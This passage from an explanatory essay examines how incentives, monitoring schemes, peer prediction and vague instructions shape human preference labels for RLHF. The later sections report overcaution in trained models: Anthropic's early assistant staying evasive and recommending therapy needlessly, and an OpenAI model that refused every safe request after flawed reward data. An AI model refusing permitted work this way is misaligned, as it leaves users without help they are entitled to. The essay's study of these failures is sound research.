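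The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the human ones did (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike. A chatbot's choice between two replies might likewise be more accurate than a tired person's, at least on a question of fact. Even so, the developer is paying for a human judgement and could have had the chatbot's for less.

Both experiments tested text summarising, not preference labelling. The rate for preference labels could be lower, because a choice takes one click and there is less typing to save. It could also be higher, because reading two long technical replies is tedious and a bare choice leaves little for anyone to detect. The figures are also old. Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to date quickly, and noted that chatbots were already learning to read images, which defeats one of the obstacles the researchers had used.

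### People who vote for free

Visitors to Arena and similar public comparison sites are not paid to vote. Nobody times them or grades their choices, and nobody can fire them, so they have no reason to conform and little reason to consult another chatbot. They also gain little from choosing carefully. A visitor who asked a real question may read both replies closely, and knows better than any contractor what she wanted, but someone trying out the site may click on whichever reply looks more impressive.

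The effect of careless votes depends on how the careless voters choose. Suppose model A would beat model B in 55% of votes if everyone read properly. If a fifth of voters choose at random, A's share falls to 54%. A still leads, but the site needs about 56% more votes to establish this with the same confidence. If that fifth instead always picks the longer reply, and B's replies are always longer, A's share falls to 44% and B takes the lead. Removing suspicious accounts would fix neither problem, because each vote looks like a matter of taste.

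### Tiredness and strain

Tiredness is a borderline case because evaluators don't choose to be tired to save effort. If an evaluator would choose correctly after a night's sleep, with the same pay and timer, her incentives aren't the immediate problem. But they may well be why she is tired. More than half of the union's respondents had at least one other job, and Pawloski described people on Mechanical Turk leaving their computers on and starting work at 3 a.m. when well-paid tasks appeared.

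Strain might also change what people like, as well as how closely they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that evaluators who work under sustained stress may come to reward different replies. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model lets each reply's score depend on the evaluator's state $s$, so that the training data reflect an average over states:

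$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}\right]$$

Suppose response A leads response B by 1 point among rested evaluators and trails by 1 point among strained ones. Rested evaluators pick A 73% of the time and strained ones 27%. If 30% of the labels come from strained evaluators, A wins 59% of comparisons overall and its apparent lead shrinks to 0.37 points. If strained evaluators supply more than half of the labels, B comes out ahead. As with other systematic errors, collecting more labels would not reveal the problem, nor would checking agreement among colleagues under the same strain.

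Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a proposed audit and a plan for a pilot study. One sign they would look for is unusually quick and intense emotional validation from a model. An audit of finished models could find that style without showing where it came from, since a model might have learned it from other training data. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labelling, not preference ranking. The link is plausible if the same people rotate between these jobs. In the union's survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer.

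### What a direct test would look like

None of this evidence comes from a study that varied pay or time and measured the effect on preference labels. The Prolific experiment comes closest in design because it assigned people to conditions at random, but it varied the rules about chatbots and measured summaries.

A direct test would give the same pairs of replies to evaluators paid either per task or by the hour, and allowed either five minutes or fifteen. In some pairs, one reply would contain a planted factual error; in others, the replies would have the same content at different lengths. If haste makes people guess, rushed evaluators should miss more of the errors and contradict themselves more often when they see a pair twice. If haste makes them judge by length, they could be consistent and still favour the longer reply. To separate conformity from haste, the experimenters could tell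 half of each group that a reviewer would score them on how often they agreed with the reviewer, and show them some of the reviewer's past choices.

Random assignment would be essential because comparing fast labels with slow ones, using the task times vendors already monitor, would be misleading. Easy pairs are quick to judge, and the fastest workers may also be the most experienced.

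## Monitoring and paying evaluators when there is no answer key

A developer has to examine an evaluator's labels to find out whether she read two replies carefully, but many pairs have no correct label to compare hers with. HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated replies, includes two answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both begin with simple platforms, move on to the ornate beds of the rich and end with modern ones. Someone who read every word could prefer either answer, so the developer couldn't tell her label from one chosen at random.

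Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* that it is nearly impossible to trace a finished model's faults back to an individual evaluator, because training pools her labels with other people's and often with machine-generated ones. They propose a way to estimate how often she pays attention without deciding which of her labels are right.

### Estimating effort from agreement

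In their model, an evaluator judges each pair carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. Careful people can still differ. If a share $p$ of them would pick reply A, and an expert would pick it with probability $p_e$, then the chance that the evaluator and the expert agree on that pair is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When careful people split evenly, $p$ is ½ and agreement is 50% however hard she works, so the pair can't be used to measure her effort. Averaged over many pairs, the formula becomes $(1 + c\eta)/2$, where $c$ measures how closely careful evaluators' preferences align with the expert's. $c$ is 1 if they always choose the same reply and 0 if their choices are unrelated. If both pick the more popular reply 77% of the time, $c$ is about 0.3.

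A fixed pass mark is risky because, at $c = 0.3$, even a perfectly careful evaluator agrees with the expert only 65% of the time. According to Coyne, when OpenAI hired evaluators for InstructGPT, it treated agreement with the researchers below 75% as a reason to reject applicants. In this model, an evaluator's expected agreement can reach 75% only if $c$ is at least 0.5. That requires pairs with a favourite that careful people and the researchers each pick about 85% of the time. A developer could use such pairs in a screening test, but applying the same mark to ordinary work might lead it to dismiss its careful evaluators.

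The alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the evaluator labels some pairs twice without being told. Her chance of giving the same answer both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

where δ (delta) measures a careful person's own inconsistency. At δ = 0 a careful person always repeats her choice, and at δ = 1 her second choice matches the first only by chance. It doesn't matter here whether other people share her taste. Someone who likes short replies should like them both times.

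Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an evaluator who is careful on 95% of pairs from one who is careful on 80%, with $c = 0.3$ and δ = 0.1. The better evaluator agrees with the expert 64.25% of the time and the worse one 62%. The expert has to check roughly 1,900 labels for that gap of 2.25 percentage points to equal two standard errors. With repeated items, the agreement rates are 92.75% and 86%, and about 106 repeats are enough to meet the same standard.

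### How many checks real data would need

Liu and colleagues estimated how many expert checks it takes to tell careful evaluators from careless ones on four preference datasets. They used human ratings, GPT-4's scores or a reward model to estimate how clearly people would favour one reply in each pair, then calculated a limit on how well any test could do. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took 100 to 500 checks per evaluator to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless evaluator and failing a careful one to a reasonable level. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear favourite.

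These figures are well below 1,900 because they rest on two deliberately optimistic assumptions, that the tester knows exactly how opinion divides on every pair and that the careless evaluator is being compared with one who is always careful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so its figure is weak evidence about human evaluators.

Monitoring is expensive even under the optimistic figures. If an evaluator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the developer assesses her weekly, an expert has to relabel a few hundred of those pairs each week. With that much expert work, the developer could hire experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

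Self-consistency checks did better in the paper's comparison, particularly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion is often close to evenly split. But the researchers simulated the repeated labels from the formula, using values of δ they chose themselves. In general, a repeated item is more informative than an expert check only if 1 − δ is larger than $c$, so the choice between them depends heavily on how consistent careful people are.

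*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some idea. Its participants chose the same reply 68% of the time after three days, which puts η(1 − δ) at about 0.36. If all of them were fully careful, δ was 0.64 and not 0.1, and the developer in the example would need about 1,260 repeats instead of 106. That is only a modest improvement on expert checks. Repeating only pairs on which the evaluator first expressed a strong preference would help, since participants stood by 74% of those choices and 59% of the slight ones. At 74% the number needed falls to about 660. (With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.)

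### Turning checks into pay

Measuring effort doesn't solve the moral hazard problem unless the evaluator has something to gain from being careful.

Suppose being careful on one more percent of her pairs takes effort the evaluator values at $2 a week. With expert checks at $c = 0.3$, this extra care raises her expected agreement rate by only 0.15 percentage points, so the developer has to pay about $13 per point of agreement to make it worthwhile. If an expert checks 100 labels a week, luck typically moves her agreement rate by nearly 5 points and her pay by about $64. With 100 repeated items at δ = 0.1, the developer needs to pay only $4.44 a point, and luck typically moves her pay by about $12.

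Most people want extra money to accept an uncertain wage. Poor monitoring makes an evaluator's pay uncertain, so it costs the developer more even when it gives the right answer on average. If an evaluator cared only about her average pay, one check would in theory be enough, because the developer could attach a large reward to it.

Liu and colleagues compare two simple ways to pay. A threshold bonus is a fixed sum for anyone who passes at least a set number of checks. Proportional pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. For each, they calculate how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort directly, and how fast this loss shrinks as the number of checks $n$ grows:

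$$\text{threshold bonus: } \Theta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}\right) \qquad \text{proportional pay: } \Theta\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means the loss shrinks at this rate, apart from a constant factor. If the developer increases the number of checks from 100 to 10,000, the loss falls about 14-fold with a threshold bonus and 100-fold with proportional pay. The paper also proves that no payment scheme can improve on the 1/$n$ rate.

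The threshold does badly because a sensible evaluator reduces her effort until she is close to it. Suppose the bonus requires her to be consistent on 88% of repeated items, with δ = 0.1. With 100 repeats, she has a 97% chance of the bonus if she is careful on 95% of pairs. With 1,000 repeats, luck matters less, and she has the same chance if she is careful on only 88%. The developer can raise the threshold to keep her from becoming less careful, but she will still stay close enough to it to miss the bonus occasionally. That risk declines slowly, and the developer has to compensate her for it.

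The ranking reverses if effort comes in only a few levels. Suppose she can be careful on either 80% or 95% of pairs. The developer can set the standard between the two, and she can't lower her effort to just meet it. The chance of misjudging her and the developer's loss then both fall exponentially with the number of checks, at the rate $\exp(-\Theta(n))$. Proportional pay can't match this, because each lucky or unlucky check still moves her wage a little. Liu and colleagues, who take the result from earlier work, think a continuous range describes labelling better. This seems right for attention, which can slip by any amount, but someone deciding whether to let a chatbot do the whole job has something closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

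The rates alone don't show which scheme is cheaper at a realistic number of checks, because the constant factors matter too. Proportional pay also gives the developer less control, according to a follow-up by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The developer can roughly predict how much effort a self-interested evaluator will make under a threshold bonus, but under proportional pay her effort depends on how tiring she finds the work, which the developer may not know.

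A developer could try to learn which deal works best by offering different ones. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a program chose among 30 combinations of bonus and threshold, with 100 repeated items in each round. By the end of 1,500 rounds, it was earning 99.6% of what the best combination would have earned. At one round a week with a single evaluator, this would take almost 29 years, so a real developer would have to experiment on many people at once and assume that they respond alike. The best combination led the simulated evaluator to be careful on only 82% of pairs, compared with an ideal of 94% if the developer could have observed effort.

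### Consistency without care

The model assumes that a careless evaluator chooses between replies by tossing a coin. But someone who always picks the longer reply will give the same answer every time an item is repeated. With δ = 0.1, a perfectly careful evaluator is consistent only 95% of the time, so any scheme that pays for consistency would pay more to the person using the shortcut, for less work. Introducing such a scheme could turn random error into a systematic bias towards length.

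Expert checks catch an evaluator who always picks the longer reply only if the expert doesn't usually pick it too. If the expert picks it 65% of the time and $c$ is 0.3, she agrees with him exactly as often as a perfectly careful colleague does. Always clicking on the left is easier to detect, because a person who does this will contradict herself every time the developer repeats a pair with the replies swapped. Swapping doesn't expose the evaluator who picks by length, because she will choose the same reply both times.

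A chatbot would also pass a check that repeats items to see whether an evaluator's answers match. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each annotated the same 50 research papers twice, and the model's two rounds matched more closely than the people's. The paper warns that this doesn't make the model more accurate, because it may repeat the same bias in each round. An evaluator who pasted every pair into a chatbot could look more conscientious than one who read them.

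Memory can also make a careless person look careful. Suppose a person guesses every answer, except that she recognises half of the repeated pairs and copies her earlier answers. She will be consistent 75% of the time, and the formula with δ = 0.1 will estimate that she was careful on 56% of pairs. A longer wait before the repeat gives her time to forget, but it also gives honest people time to change their minds, which makes consistency a less useful sign of effort.

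### Questions with known answers

Developers can also plant pairs whose answer they already know, often called golden questions. These need answers that careful people agree on, and they need to look like all the other pairs, or evaluators will save their effort for the golden questions. Planting clear cases raises $c$ in the model. If careful people and the answer key each favour the right reply 99% of the time, $c$ is 0.96. About 80 questions would then be enough to distinguish the evaluator who is careful on 95% of pairs from the one who is careful on 80%.

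In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues find such pairs cheaply by using a reward model to pick those it is most confident about, and they suggest that human experts could then filter them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

They also ran a trial with real preference data and real money. Ninety people on Prolific each chose the safer reply in nine pairs and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got the two check pairs right. For half of the participants, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. The other half saw the same pairs with an added line telling them which reply to select. The table shows participants' average accuracy on the other seven pairs.

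| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated good evaluators from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. Each group had only 45 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Two checks are too few for real use, because someone answering by coin toss would pass both a quarter of the time. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred, and warns that evaluators can game a system with too few checks.

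The main weakness of questions with certain answers is that they tend to be easy, so they can miss the harm that rushing does to judgments of hard pairs. The other seven pairs in the trial also had fairly clear answers, so the trial provides little evidence about contested pairs.

Using a reward model to select the check questions adds a further risk. If the model was trained on ratings from people who overrate length, its most confident predictions may be for pairs where the longer reply was preferred, and an evaluator who always picks the longer reply would then pass. The developer can guard against this by including pairs in which the shorter reply is plainly better, but only if it already suspects that evaluators might use this shortcut.

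*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a looser version for ordinary users, who have no pay to lose. The developer shows a user replies from two models, one known to be stronger. If the user tends to prefer the stronger model's replies, the developer takes this as a sign that the user is careful and gives their other votes more weight. This method needs no answer key, but the stronger model will sometimes give the worse reply, and a careful user with unusual taste may lose influence.

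Paying for correct answers also works less well as chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of the planted questions right and careful reading raises that to 97%. A bonus of $1 per correct answer then pays an evaluator, on average, only 2 cents more per question for reading carefully than for copying the chatbot's answer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses this problem for AI-assisted data labelling. It proposes that the developer choose together which items to send to people, how often to audit them and how much to pay, because careful labels may be disproportionately expensive on items that AI already handles well.

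### Paying for informative agreement with others

Peer prediction pays an evaluator according to how her answers relate to other people's, so it needs no expert or answer key. Paying her only for matching a colleague would bring back the problem of scoring by agreement with a reviewer. A common solution subtracts the agreement that would have happened anyway. She earns a bonus when she and a colleague give the same answer to the same question, and pays a penalty when her answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one. If she says yes to everything, the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

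That works when the questions are interchangeable, but comparisons between particular replies are not. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons, intended for RLHF among other uses. In an example with three replies, A, B and C, an evaluator compares A with B, one colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. If the evaluator picks A, she is in effect betting that A is strong and B is weak. She gains $1 if the first colleague prefers C to B and $1 if the second prefers A to C, and loses $1 for each preference that goes the other way.

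If A, C and B have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, each colleague supports her choice of A 73% of the time. She can expect to earn 92 cents by picking A and to lose 92 cents by picking B, while choosing by coin toss earns nothing on average. She doesn't know the scores, but her own preference for A is evidence about them, so she can expect to earn more by reporting it honestly.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an evaluator's best choice if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other stable arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more, although one in which everyone reverses their answers pays the same. The proof assumes that evaluators hold the same beliefs about how preferences are distributed, have no reason in advance to expect one reply to beat another, and care only about their average pay. Collecting the sets of three that the scheme needs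 can also take up to six times as many comparisons. The team tested the scheme on existing data about sushi preferences and listening on the music site Last.fm. Honest answers still did better than the alternatives, although the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

Later work relaxes the assumption that evaluators care only about their average pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for schemes that also suit cautious people, because honesty gives an evaluator at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as dishonesty would. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieve this for rankings by basing an evaluator's pay on the number of pairs of items that she and a random colleague put in the same order. Because this rewards plain agreement, it is safe only if her honest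 view of each pair is more likely than not to match her colleague's, whatever else she knows. That holds in several standard models of ranking, where evaluators know nothing in advance that favours one item over another. It fails for an evaluator who likes short replies and knows that most of her colleagues like long ones. The tests again used sushi preferences, along with artificial data.

Differing beliefs are a problem for peer prediction generally. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can compensate for these differences. Preference datasets that get most of their labels from a few dozen people may not meet that condition.

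A shared shortcut defeats these schemes more thoroughly. If everyone always picks the longer reply, their choices never contradict one another. In the scheme with three replies, they would earn an average of 67 cents per label, the highest average it can pay across all the ways of assigning the replies. Honest evaluators would earn less because they sometimes disagree. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that evaluators see nothing about the replies except which one they prefer, whereas real evaluators can also see which is longer.

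Evaluators can also consult the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The developer first has a chatbot answer the questions, then compares evaluators only across questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. A person who copies the chatbot gives the same answer to all of these, so her bonus and penalty cancel out. Evaluators gain only from agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain. A developer could in principle control for length the same way, by comparing evaluators only across pairs in which the longer reply is in the same position.

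The method identified simulated cheats in two sets of subjective labels more reliably than the others tested. It works best when the developer guesses which chatbot the cheats are using. It can catch people who copy or guess on some of their questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that different chatbots' answers usually remain correlated after this correction. Catching someone who reads the question and blends her own view with the chatbot's might therefore still require many trusted answers.

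A developer that has trusted answers may not need peer prediction. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied settings such as students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can check a few assignments. They compared many peer-prediction schemes with a simpler rule that sometimes bases a student's reward on matching the assistant and otherwise gives a fixed reward. The simpler rule gave stronger incentives with fewer checks.

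For preference labels, this costs more when careful evaluators match the trusted evaluator less often. Suppose careful reading takes 20 cents' worth of effort and the trusted evaluator checks one label in five. On contested pairs with $c = 0.3$, reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 65%, so a match has to be worth at least $6.67 to the evaluator. On pairs where careful evaluators match 98% of the time, $2.08 is enough.

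## Instructions that leave the judgement open

Paying an evaluator to read carefully helps only if careful reading leads to the answer the developer wanted. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has failed his driving test for the third time and asks what to do. Reply A lists the mistakes that examiners penalise most often and explains how to practise avoiding them. Reply B says that many good drivers fail several times and encourages him to book again. Under the guidelines, evaluators must choose the more helpful reply. Two evaluators who have both read every word could choose different replies.

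Instructions are incomplete when two careful people can follow them and give opposite answers, but that isn't always a fault. A developer who asks "Which reply do you like better?" wants to know what people like, so disagreement is legitimate and worth recording. Incompleteness is a problem when the developer had one answer in mind and didn't say so, or never noticed that there was a choice to make.

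### One word, several meanings

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one evaluator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In their view, these evaluators are measuring different things under the same name. Each may express a real preference but may not be answering the question the developer meant to ask.

Suppose 60% of evaluators read "helpful" as informative, 40% read it as supportive, and each keeps to one reading. If the developer shows them the driving-test pair again, every evaluator will choose the same reply as before and so look reliable. Yet two evaluators picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses.

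The reward model can't represent this split. A won 60% of the comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a lead of 0.4 points, so the two replies look nearly tied even though no evaluator thought they were. If 60% of next month's evaluators happen to be supportive readers, B will lead by 0.4 points instead, without anyone having changed their mind.

Evaluators who are each consistent but disagree with one another are probably not guessing. Their disagreement may still come from different values rather than different readings of the word. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using differential item functioning analysis, a method from test design that looks for questions that work differently for different groups of people. They also suggest finding out how evaluators interpret the criteria. A developer could also try a narrower wording, such as "which reply would do more to help him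 pass next time?" If the evaluators then agree, the original word was the problem, and if they still split, they disagree about the replies themselves.

It's worth finding out why raters disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause. If their values differ, a developer might build models that adapt to different users, but that would make little sense if the raters disagreed because the question was badly worded.

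### Asking for an opinion or imposing a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone collecting labels should choose between two aims. In a descriptive project, people give their own views, as in a survey, while in a prescriptive project they apply someone else's written standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, but a social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

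To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often members of each group agreed. Fleiss' kappa corrects this figure for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
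| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 74%, but people who used the two labels in the same proportions without reading the posts would have agreed about 67% of the time. The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, while the short definition made no detectable difference. People who received the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their personal views, so they had apparently relied on their own opinions.

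That middle group seems to me the closest to a lot of preference labelling, where evaluators get a word such as "harmless" and a sentence or two explaining it. But the experiment used tweets and one set of guidelines, so the effect may be larger or smaller when evaluators compare chatbot replies.

In a descriptive project, disagreement between annotators is part of the result, and taking a majority vote throws away the minority's views. In a prescriptive project, it suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If nobody has decided which kind of project it is, nobody can tell whether an agreement rate of 63% is good or bad. Röttger and colleagues call the outcome of not deciding an "undesirable middle ground", because the labels neither capture a range of beliefs nor consistently reflect one.

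Imposing a standard is hard, though, because guidelines can't cover every case. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Evaluators also need time to look things up, and a three-minute deadline is too short for that.

### What developers asked for

Anthropic deliberately left much of the judgement to workers when it gathered data for its early assistant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset that it had checked more thoroughly. It chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than by whether it agreed with their labels.

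The GitHub user jareddk posted a page of worker instructions in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The page probably comes from this project, since it contains the same reminder that lying isn't helpful. It asks workers to choose the most "helpful" and "honest" reply but doesn't define either word, and "helpful" has to cover suggested tasks as different as fixing a bug in some JavaScript and comforting a parent whose daughter has left for college. The page also warns that the AI may invent website addresses, but it asks workers to check facts only "if you can", so a worker who skipped the check and rewarded a broken link had not clearly broken any rule.

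The approach partly worked. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Pooling the workers' judgements presumably evened out some individual quirks, but not any interpretation of "helpful" that most workers shared.

OpenAI split the judgement into parts for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), evaluators ranked several replies to each prompt and rated them on 12 qualities. They rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and chose between two options for each of the others, such as whether a reply was toxic or made things up. OpenAI also screened applicants for agreement with its researchers. This screening can make up for gaps in the instructions, because people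 who already share the researchers' unwritten assumptions don't need them spelled out, but it also makes those assumptions harder for outsiders to see.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) says which criterion takes priority when criteria conflict. Meta asked people to write replies that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic reply. It gave them categories and examples of problematic replies. These instructions were for people writing example answers, not for people choosing between two answers.

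Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from the company that employed some of OpenAI's contractors, puts the criteria in a different order. Evaluators should rank replies by helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness, and explain any trade-offs they made.

Suppose a user asks how to make a stronger drain cleaner from the products under the sink. One reply gives a recipe that works but produces irritating fumes, and the other declines and suggests a plumber. A strict reading of Mercor's order favours the recipe, while Meta's favours the refusal. Each label would be right for its project, but if a developer pooled the two datasets, the reward model would receive contradictory labels from people who had all followed their instructions.

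### How Anthropic's assistant became evasive

Anthropic collected harmlessness labels separately from helpfulness labels. It asked workers to provoke the model into saying something harmful and, at each turn, to choose the *more* harmful of two replies. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one in training. In early versions, workers had to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and some found this so confusing that they made mistakes.

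The workers in this case were asked to pick the more harmful reply, not the best one, though people sometimes describe them as overcautious. Suppose someone wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. If one reply explains how to do it and the other says "I can't answer that", the worker picks the first as more harmful, and this favours the refusal. A third reply might explain that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal. If the worker sees this explanation beside the flat refusal, neither is harmful, and her instructions give her no reason to prefer the explanation. She might even mark it as more harmful because it discusses the subject.

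The procedure continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the later parts mostly showed what a model should avoid. The data therefore contained little guidance on how a model should handle a hostile user well.

At one stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attribute this to crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

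The labels were only part of the cause. A flat refusal is easy to learn, and training had pushed the model's harmlessness score to the top of the range found in the data while its helpfulness score still had room to rise. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, without changing any labels. For future data, the team planned to have workers choose the best reply available, which it hoped would produce what it called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

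For the model comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic gave crowd workers a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. According to the paper, this instruction is why harmlessness scores did not differ more between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

The new assistant did engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. But this result can't be attributed to the revised sentence alone, because Anthropic also changed how replies were judged. A language model chose between replies to harmful prompts according to roughly ten written principles, and the training used no human harm labels.

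### How OpenAI trained a model to refuse everything

OpenAI ran into a problem similar to Anthropic's, but without the vague instructions and inexperienced workers that might seem to explain it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the annotators had spent several months labelling similar prompts and had detailed guidelines for scoring replies from 1 to 7. A good refusal of a dangerous request should get a 7, a long-winded refusal a lower score, and a reply containing forbidden content a 1.

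One gap in the instructions concerned users who mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is sensible for American users. But a model that learned this preference would give the same number to people in countries where it's useless.

A more damaging gap was that the instructions asked annotators to produce and rate four diverse replies to each prompt, but didn't say how often the replies to a *safe* request should include a refusal. Only about a third of the safe requests got one. The annotators had roughly as many dangerous requests, and for those they supplied good refusals with high ratings. The reward model was therefore trained on about three highly rated refusals for every poorly rated one.

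The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety labels made up only about 1% of its data. The language model trained on those scores got a perfect score for safety, but it also refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

Those labels could all have been correct. An auditor who checked them individually, or measured agreement between annotators, might have found nothing wrong, because the problem was that nobody had made certain comparisons. According to Mu and colleagues, developers often notice such problems only after training has finished.

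The team repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. It also had to explain to annotators, with examples, what "diverse" meant. A second model, trained on the corrected data, no longer refused everything, though it still refused too much.

The researchers then tried writing the standard down in pieces and having a language model apply it. They turned the policy into short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules say which combinations are good for which kind of request: a refusal is ideal for some and unacceptable for others. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $c$, the total reward is

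$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Most of the terms $\phi_i$ are the grader's estimated probabilities that particular statements are true, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each one counts. The team generated sets of four replies whose correct order followed from the rules, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. If the model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process (a harmless request about computers), it loses reward directly, even if nobody has labelled an example of that mistake.

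Researchers on the team, who didn't know which model had written which reply, judged the results as follows.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Corrected human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules applied by a language model | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance, but the human labels produced the safer model, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. The comparison also tests more than the wording, because the human labels had to pass through a reward model and the rules didn't. That difference is a large part of why the missing refusals mattered so much in only one case.

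The method still relied on some human labels. Researchers labelled 518 replies and used them to refine the wording of the grader's questions. The grader also had to be a capable model. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

### How much evaluators have to decide for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI found these gaps because their models behaved in obviously undesirable ways. Several researchers have tried to use the labels themselves to measure how much room the instructions leave for interpretation.

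*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluators to judges, who must use discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. In one example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours may be the most accurate, but one that says to relax and sleep more will cause less anxiety, and another sends the user to a doctor. An evaluator has to decide which of these aims matters most, and her label won't show that she made this decision.

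The team took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which of two replies followed each principle better, or whether neither was better. They did this for Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public set of safety labels. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so an evaluator would have to weigh one principle against the other. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same reply or none favoured either reply.

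When the principles agreed on which response was better, human labels favoured the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% for general preferences, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these contrary labels arbitrary.

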